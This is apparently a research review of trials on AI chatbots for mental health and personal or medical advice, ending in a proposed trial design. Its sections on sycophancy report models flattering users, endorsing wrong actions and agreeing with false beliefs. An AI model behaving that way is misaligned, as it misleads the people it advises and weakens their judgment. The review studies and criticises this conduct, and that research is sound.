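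After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire (interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire (from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Rosie also made no clear difference to emergency visits, contraception, sleep or the share of mothers who had a check-up after the birth. The share who had a check-up might be a fairer test of a chatbot that provides health information.

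These intervals exclude a reduction in depression of much more than one point. But most participants had little depression to reduce. Their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3, so at least half could not have improved by 3.5 points, the difference between Therabot users and the waiting list. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot with 30 women and the same kind of control group, also found low scores at the start.

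Norell and colleagues suggest that the books and the contact with staff may have narrowed the difference between the groups. This is possible, since reading to a baby is pleasant and friendly staff might help an anxious mother. But it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because scores were already so good that neither the book club nor Rosie had much room to improve them.

Nearly everyone in the Rosie group (98.4%) asked at least one question, though the researchers paid them 50 cents per question, up to $45. Mothers who used Rosie more had higher anxiety scores, by 1.63 points (0.18 to 3.09), but worried mothers probably ask more questions.

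One result pointed to possible harm. Among women who joined while pregnant, the Rosie group reported 40% more pregnancy complications (rate ratio 1.40, interval 1.02 to 1.92). The difference did not appear in an analysis of the whole year, and women may have learned from Rosie to recognise symptoms that others overlooked. The trial also measured so many outcomes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

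### Feeling better for an hour and feeling better for a month

Heffner and colleagues measured happiness within minutes and found a clear benefit. Kirk and colleagues found a benefit to mood within minutes but none to emotional health after a month. The larger version of the hobbies trial also found only a temporary rise.

These results are compatible, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each of Kirk's conversations with a warmer chatbot raised someone's mood by 2.53 points and that the effect lasted an hour, which is a guess. With five conversations a week and 112 waking hours, the person's average mood over the week would rise by:

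2.53 × 5 ÷ 112 ≈ 0.11 points out of 100

A questionnaire about the past two weeks would not detect this. A conversation can improve well-being a month later only if it changes something lasting, such as a habit, a relationship or a way of thinking. Therapy and good advice both aim to do that. The difference in depression between Therabot users and people on the waiting list was as large four weeks after the daily prompts stopped as it had been before, although users could still open the app.

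Apart from the Rosie trial, the year-long evidence is observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the second survey measured all three at the same time. Someone who had lost a friend or become depressed might well have seen fewer people and turned to a chatbot for company.

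### Whether the control explains the pattern

| Control | Chatbot | Reported by | Length | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Therabot | The Mental Elf | 4 weeks, follow-up at 8 | Anxiety 0.79 SD lower at 8 weeks (0.32 to 1.26 lower) |
| Waiting list | Woebot | 2 Minute Medicine | 6 weeks | Large improvement in symptoms |
| No chat, with access later | ChatMind | Kuta and colleagues | 3 weeks | Depression 0.47 SD lower (0.11 to 0.84 lower); no clear change in well-being |
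| Ordinary ChatGPT | ChatMind | Kuta and colleagues | 3 weeks | Depression 0.03 SD lower (0.46 lower to 0.39 higher) |
| Short written entries | Custom chatbot | Heffner and colleagues | 15 minutes, no follow-up | Happiness about 0.5 SD higher (0.3 to 0.7 higher) |
| Colder chatbot | Llama 3.1 70B | Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Emotional health 0.00 SD different (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Political topics | Llama 3.1 70B | Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Emotional health 0.06 SD worse with emotional topics (0.01 to 0.11 worse) |
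| Free choice of topic | ChatGPT | Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Loneliness 0.03 higher with personal topics (about 0.005 to 0.055 higher) |
| Monthly children's book | Rosie | Gallagher | 12 months | Depression 0.23 points lower (1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) |

Chatbots did well against waiting lists but made little or no lasting difference compared with another chatbot or a monthly book. The type of control can't fully explain this gap, because the trials also differed in population and purpose. The Therabot and Woebot trials offered therapy to people with symptoms. Kirk, Fang and Norell recruited people with or without symptoms and offered them conversation or health information. Rosie could hardly have matched Woebot's results even against a waiting list, since most of its users were not depressed or anxious at the start.

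Kuta's trial is the only one in the table that tests the same therapy chatbot in the same population against different controls. The apparent benefit for depression is 0.47 SD compared with no chat, but 0.03 SD compared with ChatGPT. The 0.44 SD difference is ChatGPT's own effect compared with no chat. The interval for that effect runs from 0.06 to 0.82, so the choice of control may have mattered a great deal in this trial or hardly at all.

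## Measuring decision quality when a language model gives the advice

A trial may need thousands of people to detect a benefit to well-being, so researchers could instead measure the quality of people's decisions, as they do when they test decision aids. They would have to adapt the measures because a conversation with a language model, unlike a decision aid, has no fixed set of options and facts.

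### How people do with a model's help

The easiest way to test a medical chatbot is to give it written cases and mark its answers. Bean and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, checked whether models that do well on this test also help the public. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers first gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ scenarios describing ten medical conditions. They then randomly assigned volunteers to work through the scenarios either with one of these models or, in the control group, by another method, which for most people was a search engine. All the volunteers said what they thought the problem was and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E.

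*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of volunteers (1,298) and how often the models and their users identified the condition. The other figures in the table come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
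| People using a model | Under 34.5% | About 43% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone. They also named the condition less often than people without one, by at least 12.5 percentage points. If each of the four groups had about 325 people, the 95% confidence interval for a 12.5-point gap would be about 5 to 20 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

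According to the University of Oxford (2026), one reason for the poor results is that users often didn't know what information to give the model. In the test without users, the model had the whole scenario. The models' own advice was also a problem, because more than four in ten participants would still have chosen the wrong course of action if they had all copied the model's recommendation.

The Decoder points out that the volunteers were acting out a script, and that someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms differently. The researchers also connected to the models directly, without the instructions that companies add to their consumer chatbots.

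These models are now old, and newer ones might get more information from their users. Hua and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Doctors wrote four cases that each began with a vague message. In one, a patient was vomiting and blamed food poisoning. Later messages revealed that this patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. None of the models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

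A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12, though only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The models also corrected most of the unsafe plans that patients mentioned, even without the instruction. This is a small demonstration, with one run per case and no human users, so it can't replace a repeat of Bean's trial with current models.

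*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involved human users. From November 2025 to May 2026, it compared a minimally prompted chatbot with two more structured ones that helped patients prepare for an appointment. Because every group used a language model, the study can't show whether any of the chatbots was better than a search engine.

### One decision, before, during and after

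Bean and colleagues could mark people's answers because each scenario had a right answer, but many personal decisions don't have one. Suppose Tom, a 41-year-old teacher with two young children, asks a language model whether to leave his job. To judge the quality of his decision, researchers would need to collect information at four points.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the chat | Tom's account of his situation, what matters to him, which way he is leaning and how sure he feels |
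| During the chat | The full transcript, including who raised each option and what the model asked before recommending one |
| Straight after | What he knows, what matters to him now, which option he prefers and how sure he feels |
| Three months later | What he did, whom else he consulted and whether he regrets it |

People in the control group would answer the same questions at the same times.

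A transcript is easier to get from a chat with a language model than from a clinic visit, which researchers have to record. *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations* (2025) used 157 filmed consultations to develop an automatic score for how much doctor and patient decided together. Researchers could try a similar score on chats, but they would first need to check it against human judgements.

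One transcript won't cover everything if Tom later asks another chatbot or his sister, but a diary can fill some of the gaps. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients shared that day's conversations with language models and described what part the model and any doctor had played in their care.

Researchers should also check what Tom did, because a resignation letter is better evidence than his own report. They could also ask him the usual question about who controlled the decision, replacing the doctor with the model. His answer may be unreliable, because he could feel that he decided alone even after the model had steered him.

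### What Tom needs to know

Researchers can take the questions for a PSA aid's knowledge test from the aid itself. Taking Tom's questions from his transcript would be a mistake, because if the model had told him the wrong notice period, he would score a point for repeating it. It would also be unclear what to ask someone in the control group who had talked about gardening.

The researchers could instead show Tom's written account to a careers adviser before the chat. The adviser would list the reasonable options and the facts the decision depends on, such as how long Tom's savings would last, what would happen to his pension and whether his school allows part-time work. The researchers could then ask Tom about these facts and check his answers against his bank balance, contract and pension statement. They would ask the same questions whichever group he was in.

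This takes more work than using one test for everyone, and two advisers might write different lists. Tom's score also couldn't be compared with that of someone deciding whether to move house. The average scores of large randomised groups could still be compared, because both groups should have a similar mix of problems and advisers.

The adviser might also miss a good option that the model suggests. A second adviser, who doesn't know which group Tom is in, could judge any new options afterwards. Otherwise the test would penalise the model for one of the most useful things it can do.

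Researchers should ask most of the knowledge questions only after the chat. If they asked Tom about his pension beforehand, he might look up the answers whatever the model said, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

### What Tom wants

Researchers have to record a participant's values before the chat because the model may change them. For example, the participant could rate the importance of three things from 0 to 10, once before the chat and once after it. An adviser who hasn't seen the transcript would rate how well each option provides those three things.

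| | Importance before | Importance after | Stay full time | Work four days | Resign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Time with his children | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Interesting work | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The fit of each option is the sum of importance × rating. With the values Tom reported before the chat, working four days scores 130, staying full time 116 and resigning 112. With the values he reported after it, resigning scores 128, working four days 122 and staying full time 100. If Tom resigns, his choice is the best match for his later values but the worst for his earlier ones.

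Neither result is clearly the right one. Decision aids are partly meant to help people work out what matters to them, and Tom may have realised that he cared about money mainly out of habit. Or the model may have praised his courage until a steady income seemed unimportant. Researchers should report both scores and ask about his values again at three months, when the effect of the praise may have worn off. People's ratings also drift without any advice, and researchers could use the control group to measure by how much.

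Mentioning Tom's values doesn't show that the model took them into account. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two medical cases, either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements of what the patient wanted, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values whenever they were stated. They also rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5, and the statements changed this rating by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but that shift is 4 points, so the correct figures are about 13% to 27%.

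When a statement implied a clear direction, the share of shifts in that direction ranged from 62.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. When Basu had GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering, its recommendations became slightly less responsive to those values.

The evidence is thin, because there were only two cases, each model answered each version once, and the models graded their own recommendations. A small shift can also be correct, since someone with chest pain may need the same tests whatever they prefer. But the experiment suggests that researchers in Tom's trial could usefully rerun his conversation with the opposite values and see whether the recommendation changes.

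Basu also found that the models differed when no preference was stated. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations at 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0. If this extends to careers, the advice Tom gets could depend on which app he uses.

### How sure Tom feels

When a language model gives the advice, a fall in decisional conflict may not be an improvement, because the model can make people feel informed and certain by agreeing with them.

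*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines this kind of flattery in advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by the forum's community to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

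Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows the endorsed group's average minus the criticised group's, on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

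| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the response | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
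| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants preferred flattery, but it made them more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

The experiments had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure. Certainty is also harder to call a mistake in the third experiment, because some participants with real conflicts may have been in the right, whereas the imagined disputes came from posts where most readers had blamed the writer. Stated intentions, such as a willingness to apologise, don't always lead to action.

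The Decisional Conflict Scale, which Cheng and colleagues did not use, would probably detect the same effect. If a model's reply describes Tom's wish to leave as a sign of self-respect, he could feel surer and clearer about his values without learning anything.

*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a pilot trial with people considering genetic tests for cancer risk. Average decisional conflict was 33 out of 100 with the chatbot and 53 in the control group, but knowledge rose by less than one point out of 10 in both groups. Flattery could explain this result, but patients may also have known enough already and needed help thinking the decision through, or may simply have felt supported. Researchers would need to measure knowledge and congruence to tell whether a chatbot that lowers conflict has also improved decisions.

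Tests of language model advice also need a control group, because ordinary conversation can greatly reduce decisional conflict. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, the average conflict score of patients who had only the usual counselling fell from about 57 to about 10. Adding a decision aid made no further difference (−0.05 points, interval −2.57 to 2.47).

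### Trials of language models as decision aids

A few researchers have given patients a language model in place of a decision aid, and most measured decisional conflict. In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse or bladder problems to use GPT-4o before their first appointment, after it or not at all. Decisional conflict did not differ significantly between the groups straight afterwards (P = 0.69) or at three months (P = 0.88).

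The chatbot may still have helped. With about 42 people per group, a comparison of two groups would have 80% power only for an effect of about 0.6 SD or larger, and conflict was low, which left little room for improvement. Wood and colleagues did ask whether patients understood their diagnosis, and the groups gave similar answers. By three months, patients in the chatbot groups were more likely to be using a chatbot at home, although the trial had found no benefit from it.

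Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, report better results with a chatbot than with usual care among the first 51 patients in a trial for people with arthritis of the hip or knee. Patients who used the chatbot before seeing a surgeon scored 8.3 for being unclear about their values, compared with 22.6 with usual care (P = 0.04). They also had lower conflict scores on three other measures, with P values between 0.029 and 0.044. None of these four differences would be statistically significant after a simple correction for the scale's 16 statements, which would lower the threshold to about 0.003. The abstract reports on anxiety but mentions no test of what patients knew about the operation, so the chatbot may have informed them or only reassured them.

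*Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Gan and colleagues with 60 patients who were giving consent for treatment. Patients were less anxious immediately afterwards if ChatGPT had helped to answer their questions. Surgeons interpreted ChatGPT's answers for the patients, so the result applies to ChatGPT and a surgeon together.

The registry entry for *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023) describes a more direct comparison of a chatbot built on language models with ordinary decision aid booklets, to find out which leads to more informed decisions. The patients have cataracts, so the options and facts are known in advance, and a knowledge test should work much better for them than it would for Tom.

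### Why satisfaction is a poor outcome

Tom's satisfaction with the advice may not show how good it is, though he could rate it out of ten in a few seconds. Cheng's participants gave higher ratings to flattering advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. They also couldn't easily tell that it was flattery. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that people judged the flattering and critical models equally objective.

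Satisfied users may also miss differences in quality that experts notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models favourably. ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. These panels are too small to rank the models, but they show why high user ratings can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

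Correct advice can be unpopular too. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India often saw a chatbot's advice to rest as a failure to treat the patient. Several thought a consultation without a prescription had little value.

Companies also train their models partly on users' ratings, so a model can become better at earning high ratings without becoming better at giving advice.

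Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes a study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who retrained five models to be warmer and compared more than 400,000 responses. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The gap in accuracy was widest when users expressed feelings such as sadness. People asking for personal advice often express such feelings.

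The researchers also trained models to sound colder. These models were as accurate as the originals, so retraining alone did not cause the errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes instructions for adding warmth that require every factual detail to stay the same, so the researchers had not asked for less accurate answers.

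In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined disputes, some replies had a warm, human tone and others a neutral one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they would make amends. This doesn't contradict the Oxford study, because Cheng and colleagues decided in advance whether each reply would endorse the user. A friendly tone may do little harm when the content is fixed, but training a model to be friendly can change the content. The Oxford researchers tested only the models, so their study doesn't show how many people would have believed the errors.

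People can also prefer the chatbot that gives better advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for more context to the model it was based on. Asking for context is probably an improvement, since Bean's volunteers often left out important information. But the ratings alone couldn't establish that, because people might have liked a flattering chatbot just as much.

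### Expert ratings of advice

A trial like Tom's would be slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to show experienced people several pieces of advice and ask which is best. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. For each request, they collected two highly rated human replies and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write one more. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others who give advice in their work then rated the replies without knowing where they came from. This study and a second one had 210 raters in total.

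The raters preferred both models to the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. This evidence is useful because all four replies addressed the same problem and blinding kept the raters from simply favouring humans. However, the raters often guessed which replies came from AI.

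A rating for long-term benefit is still a prediction. Nobody followed the people who had asked for help, so the study can't show whether they would have taken the advice or been glad they did. Raters also saw only a short post and a single reply, so they could judge whether the advice suited the person as described, but not whether the post left out something important. Missing information was a large part of the problem in Bean's trial.

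Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not technically be experts. More qualified raters might not make the ratings more reliable, since the experts who judged harmful advice for Luettgau's trial often disagreed. Ratings are probably most useful for catching clear mistakes, such as a wrong notice period, before participants use a model.

### Checking advice against a formal model

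When researchers can calculate the consequences of a decision, they don't have to rely on opinion to judge it. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes how Choukhmane and colleagues at MIT and Stanford did this for saving and investing. They asked 1,000 people to write prompts for an AI financial adviser, then simulated people from age 22 to 90 with different incomes, savings and job histories. At each stage, they gave GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash a prompt from someone in a similar situation and turned the reply into a financial decision.

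They compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread their spending over their lives. Following the AI advice would bring people's behaviour closer to the theory. The simulated people saved more while working and moved from shares into safer investments as they aged. The models were weaker at adjusting spending after a change in income, and recommended drawing down savings too slowly in retirement.

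The simulation also showed differences that a rater reading one reply would probably miss. Prompts by people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 (about 4%) less wealth at age 60 than prompts by people with high literacy. Prompts by women led to nearly $60,000 less than prompts by men. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in how women and men wrote their prompts, and the rest came from the models recommending fewer shares when the same prompt came from a woman.

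However, the simulated people follow every recommendation for almost 70 years, whereas real people may ignore the advice, misunderstand it or sell their shares in a panic. Less wealth is also not always a worse outcome. A woman who dislikes risk might reasonably choose fewer shares and accept a lower return. Recommending this would serve her well if the advice were based on what she had said about risk, but advice based only on her sex would be a guess about her preferences.

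The method also needs a good theory of the decision, and most personal problems don't have one. A formal model could calculate how long Tom's savings would last if he resigned and how each option would affect his pension, but not how much income he should give up for an extra day a week with his children.

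## A trial design that separates advice from conversation

Suppose Tom, the teacher who asked a language model whether to resign, is happier six months later than he would have been without the chat. The advice may have helped him, or just talking about his job for 20 minutes may have. The hobbies trial can't show which, because its groups differed in both topic and advice. Researchers could find out by varying the two independently.

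The following trial design is a proposal based on the evidence on decision aids and chatbots. Researchers have used many of its parts before, but they would need to pilot the full design.

### Who takes part

Everyone in the trial should face a real decision that they have not yet made. Before the coin toss in Levitt's study, people said how likely they were to make the change. Those who answered very likely or very unlikely saw a message that they seemed to have made up their minds, and could then leave or carry on. In a trial of AI advice, volunteers could also name at least two options they were still considering and the date by which they expected to choose. Researchers should direct anyone in immediate danger to urgent help instead of enrolling them.

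Before randomisation, each person would write a short account of the decision they face, say what matters to them, and complete a well-being questionnaire. People later assigned to chat about hobbies would do this too, so that all the groups start with the same kinds of problem.

### Five groups

Four groups would chat with the same model for the same length of time, and a fifth would have no chat.

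| | Model gives advice | Model withholds advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Own problem** | Problem with advice | Problem only |
| **Hobby** | Hobby with advice | Hobby only |

If Tom is in the group that discusses a problem and receives advice, the model might explain how resigning would affect his pension and suggest asking for a four-day week. If he is in the problem-only group, the model asks what a good week would look like and sums up his answers, but offers no facts or suggestions. In the no-chat group, he uses his usual sources, such as his sister, a search engine or his union.

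Five groups give ten possible comparisons.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Problem with advice minus problem only | Advice on a decision, beyond the effect of discussing it |
| Hobby with advice minus hobby only | Advice on a hobby, beyond the effect of discussing it |
| Problem only minus hobby only | Discussing a problem instead of a hobby, without advice |
| Problem with advice minus hobby with advice | Getting advice on a problem instead of a hobby |
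| Problem with advice minus hobby only | The topic and the advice combined |
| Problem only minus hobby with advice | Neither effect alone, because topic and advice both change |
| Problem with advice minus no chat | Everything the model adds to people's usual sources |
| Problem only minus no chat | Talking a problem through with a model |
| Hobby with advice minus no chat | A hobby chat that includes tips |
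| Hobby only minus no chat | Casual conversation |

The main comparison should be between the two groups that discuss their own problem, because only the advice differs. The comparison between advice and no chat matters more to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, but it also includes the effect of spending extra time on the study. In an experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on that stage than people who did not, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the extra time.

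Researchers could also test whether advice helps more with a problem than with a hobby. If advice raised well-being by 0.08 SD for problems and 0.03 SD for hobbies, the extra benefit would be 0.05 SD. This estimate combines the random errors of four averages instead of two, so the trial would need twice as many people per group for the same precision. Researchers would have to treat it as a secondary result unless the trial were much larger.

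### How to withhold advice

Language models tend to give advice even when nobody asks for it, as the hobby chats showed, and telling them not to might not be enough. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, because they wanted a neutral chatbot and models tend to flatter. They had GPT-4o write a reply, then used a second call to the model to remove any validating language. Researchers could remove suggestions in the same way, then use an automated grader like the one in the hobbies trial to count the advice that remained.

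People would need to check the grader's work, because a question can contain a suggestion. "Have you thought about working part time?" gives Tom an option he may have missed. Removing advice also shortens replies, so the problem-only model should ask more questions to fill the time.

Researchers must also decide whether facts count as advice. If both groups that discuss a problem receive the same facts, the comparison tests only the recommendation. For a first trial, it makes more sense to withhold both facts and recommendations from the problem-only group and test their combined effect, because information is a large part of what an adviser offers. A sixth group could later receive balanced facts without a recommendation, much as people do from a decision aid.

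People who describe a painful problem and get no suggestions may feel let down, which could make advice look better than it is. Researchers should tell volunteers in advance that some versions of the chatbot only listen. Edmond and colleagues recommend measuring expectations and credibility, which would help show whether disappointment explains a difference between the versions.

### What to measure and when

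| When | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | Mood |
| A few days later | Knowledge, values-choice congruence and decisional conflict |
| After the date for deciding | What the person did |
| Once the choice has had time to matter | Preference-linked outcomes and well-being |
| Throughout | Harms to each person |

All participants should answer the questions about knowledge and congruence at the same point, a few days after randomisation, because people in the no-chat group need time to consult their usual sources.

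Researchers should ask every group the same question about what they did, such as "Have you resigned?", because people who received no advice can't say whether they followed it. Researchers could check some answers against documents, such as a booking confirmation, or a friend's report. About 30% of Levitt's participants named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done. Among participants with both reports after two months, 61.4% said they had done what the coin indicated, compared with 58.0% according to their friends or relatives. The small gap is encouraging, but people who name a witness may be more honest than people who don't.

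To measure preference-linked outcomes, the trial might ask Tom before randomisation to say what he hopes for and fears, such as being home for dinner and missing mortgage payments, and to rate how much each matters to him. Later, he would report which of these had happened.

The right time to measure well-being depends on the decision. A change in bedtime could affect someone within weeks, but Levitt found a clear benefit from major changes only at six months. Researchers could, for example, set the main follow-up at six weeks for habits, six months for jobs or relationships, and later for some operations. They should assign each decision to a schedule before randomisation so the chat can't influence the timing.

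To measure harms, researchers should count everyone whose depression or anxiety got worse, as in the hobbies trial, and everyone who reported a serious event such as a large financial loss or delayed medical care. A panel that doesn't know who was in which group would judge whether each event was serious. Some harms may not affect mood. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people who used a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups' emotional well-being did not differ.

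### Why everyone stays in the analysis

The main analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who left the chat early or ignored the advice. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. If the advice upset 50 people so much that they stopped taking part, leaving them out would hide that harm and make the advice look better than it was.

Akbulut and colleagues reported results only for people who finished all five days, although dropout did not differ significantly between their groups. Ibrahim and colleagues followed intention-to-treat principles and used a statistical method to account for missing answers. The method assumes that people who dropped out resemble those who stayed and had given similar answers until then, so it can't correct for differences the questionnaires didn't record.

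In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of people in the chat groups did not finish, compared with 10% of people with no chatbot. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout between conditions (P = 0.36), but that P value is consistent with a test of only three groups, presumably the three with chatbots. If the trial's four groups were equal in size, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 5.7 percentage points. Part of the gap may exist because people in the chat groups had to complete 12 sessions to count as finishing, while the others had to complete only two surveys. A trial with a no-chat group should therefore try to get the final questionnaire from everyone, including people who have stopped chatting. Luettgau and colleagues raised the pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 for the follow-up, and about 95% of people returned.

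Researchers will also want to know how much the advice helped the people who acted on it. Comparing people who followed the advice with those who didn't would be as misleading here as in the hobbies trial. It would be better for the model to write a recommendation for every participant before randomisation. Only people in the group that discusses a problem and receives advice would see theirs, but researchers could check how many people in both problem groups did what the model had recommended. They could then use Levitt's method, dividing the difference in well-being by the difference in the share who did as recommended. For example, if 45% of the advice group and 35% of the problem-only group did as recommended, and well-being differed by 0.03 SD, the effect of doing as recommended would be 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.3 SD.

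This calculation assumes that advice affects well-being only by changing whether people do what the model recommends, and that nobody does the opposite because the model recommended it. The first assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, because advice can reassure or annoy people who never act on it. If reassurance accounted for 0.02 of the 0.03 SD, the effect of acting on the advice would be only 0.1 SD. The result would apply only to people whose behaviour the advice changed.

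### Showing that two groups are equal

If advice makes no difference to well-being, researchers will need more than a failure to find a difference to show that the two groups are equal for practical purposes. They can use the two tests described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017). With a margin of 0.1 SD, for example, one tests whether the difference is above −0.1 SD and the other whether it is below 0.1 SD. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

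When the true difference is zero, the number of people needed is:

n per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ margin² ≈ 17.13 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,713

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each test, and the 1.282 gives an 80% chance that both tests succeed. With 1,713 people per group, the 90% interval extends about 0.056 SD on either side of the estimate, so the observed difference must be smaller than about 0.044 SD for both to succeed.

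Well-being before the chat predicts much of the variation in later scores. If the two correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes 0.7², or 49%, of that variation:

1,713 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 874

Subtracting each person's earlier score from their later one would help less, and would require about 1,030 people per group.

These figures rise steeply if advice has a small effect or the margin is narrower.

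| Margin (SD) | True difference (SD) | People per group, with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | about 870 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | about 3,260 |
| 0.05 | 0 | about 3,490 |

The second row uses the diluted gain that better decisions might produce. If the advice truly had that effect, researchers running a trial with only 870 people per group would have about a 36% chance of declaring the groups equal.

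A margin of 0.1 SD may also be too wide. If advice led 18.6 extra people in every 100 to a better option, an average gain of 0.1 SD would mean more than half an SD for each of them, which many people would consider worth having. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is practical, but it lets researchers with little funding dismiss larger differences as trivial. Researchers should base the margin on what would matter to participants and set it before they see the results.

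The sample for measuring well-being would be less adequate for measuring harms. If 7% of people in each group got worse, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of 874 would extend about 2.4 percentage points either way. If none of 874 people suffered some rare disaster, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 290.

### When the model changes

A decision aid usually stays the same throughout a trial, but a company can replace a language model within months or alter it without changing its name. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which concerns AI systems that analyse data, counts any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, including an unannounced update by the provider, as a new version. A trial of advice should use the same definition. Otherwise, people who join in March may get a different treatment from those who join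 in June.

The simplest remedy is to use the same model version throughout the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. This kept the treatment constant, but the model was already more than a year old when the experiments began. Researchers can save a copy of an open model and repeat the trial later, but that copy will also become outdated.

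*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration, and reporting the population, comparison and period with the result. A trial might conclude that, among British adults facing a decision, advice from a named model version changed well-being by 0.02 SD over six months compared with the same conversation without advice. This is more specific than "AI advice does not work", so readers can tell which later models it might apply to.

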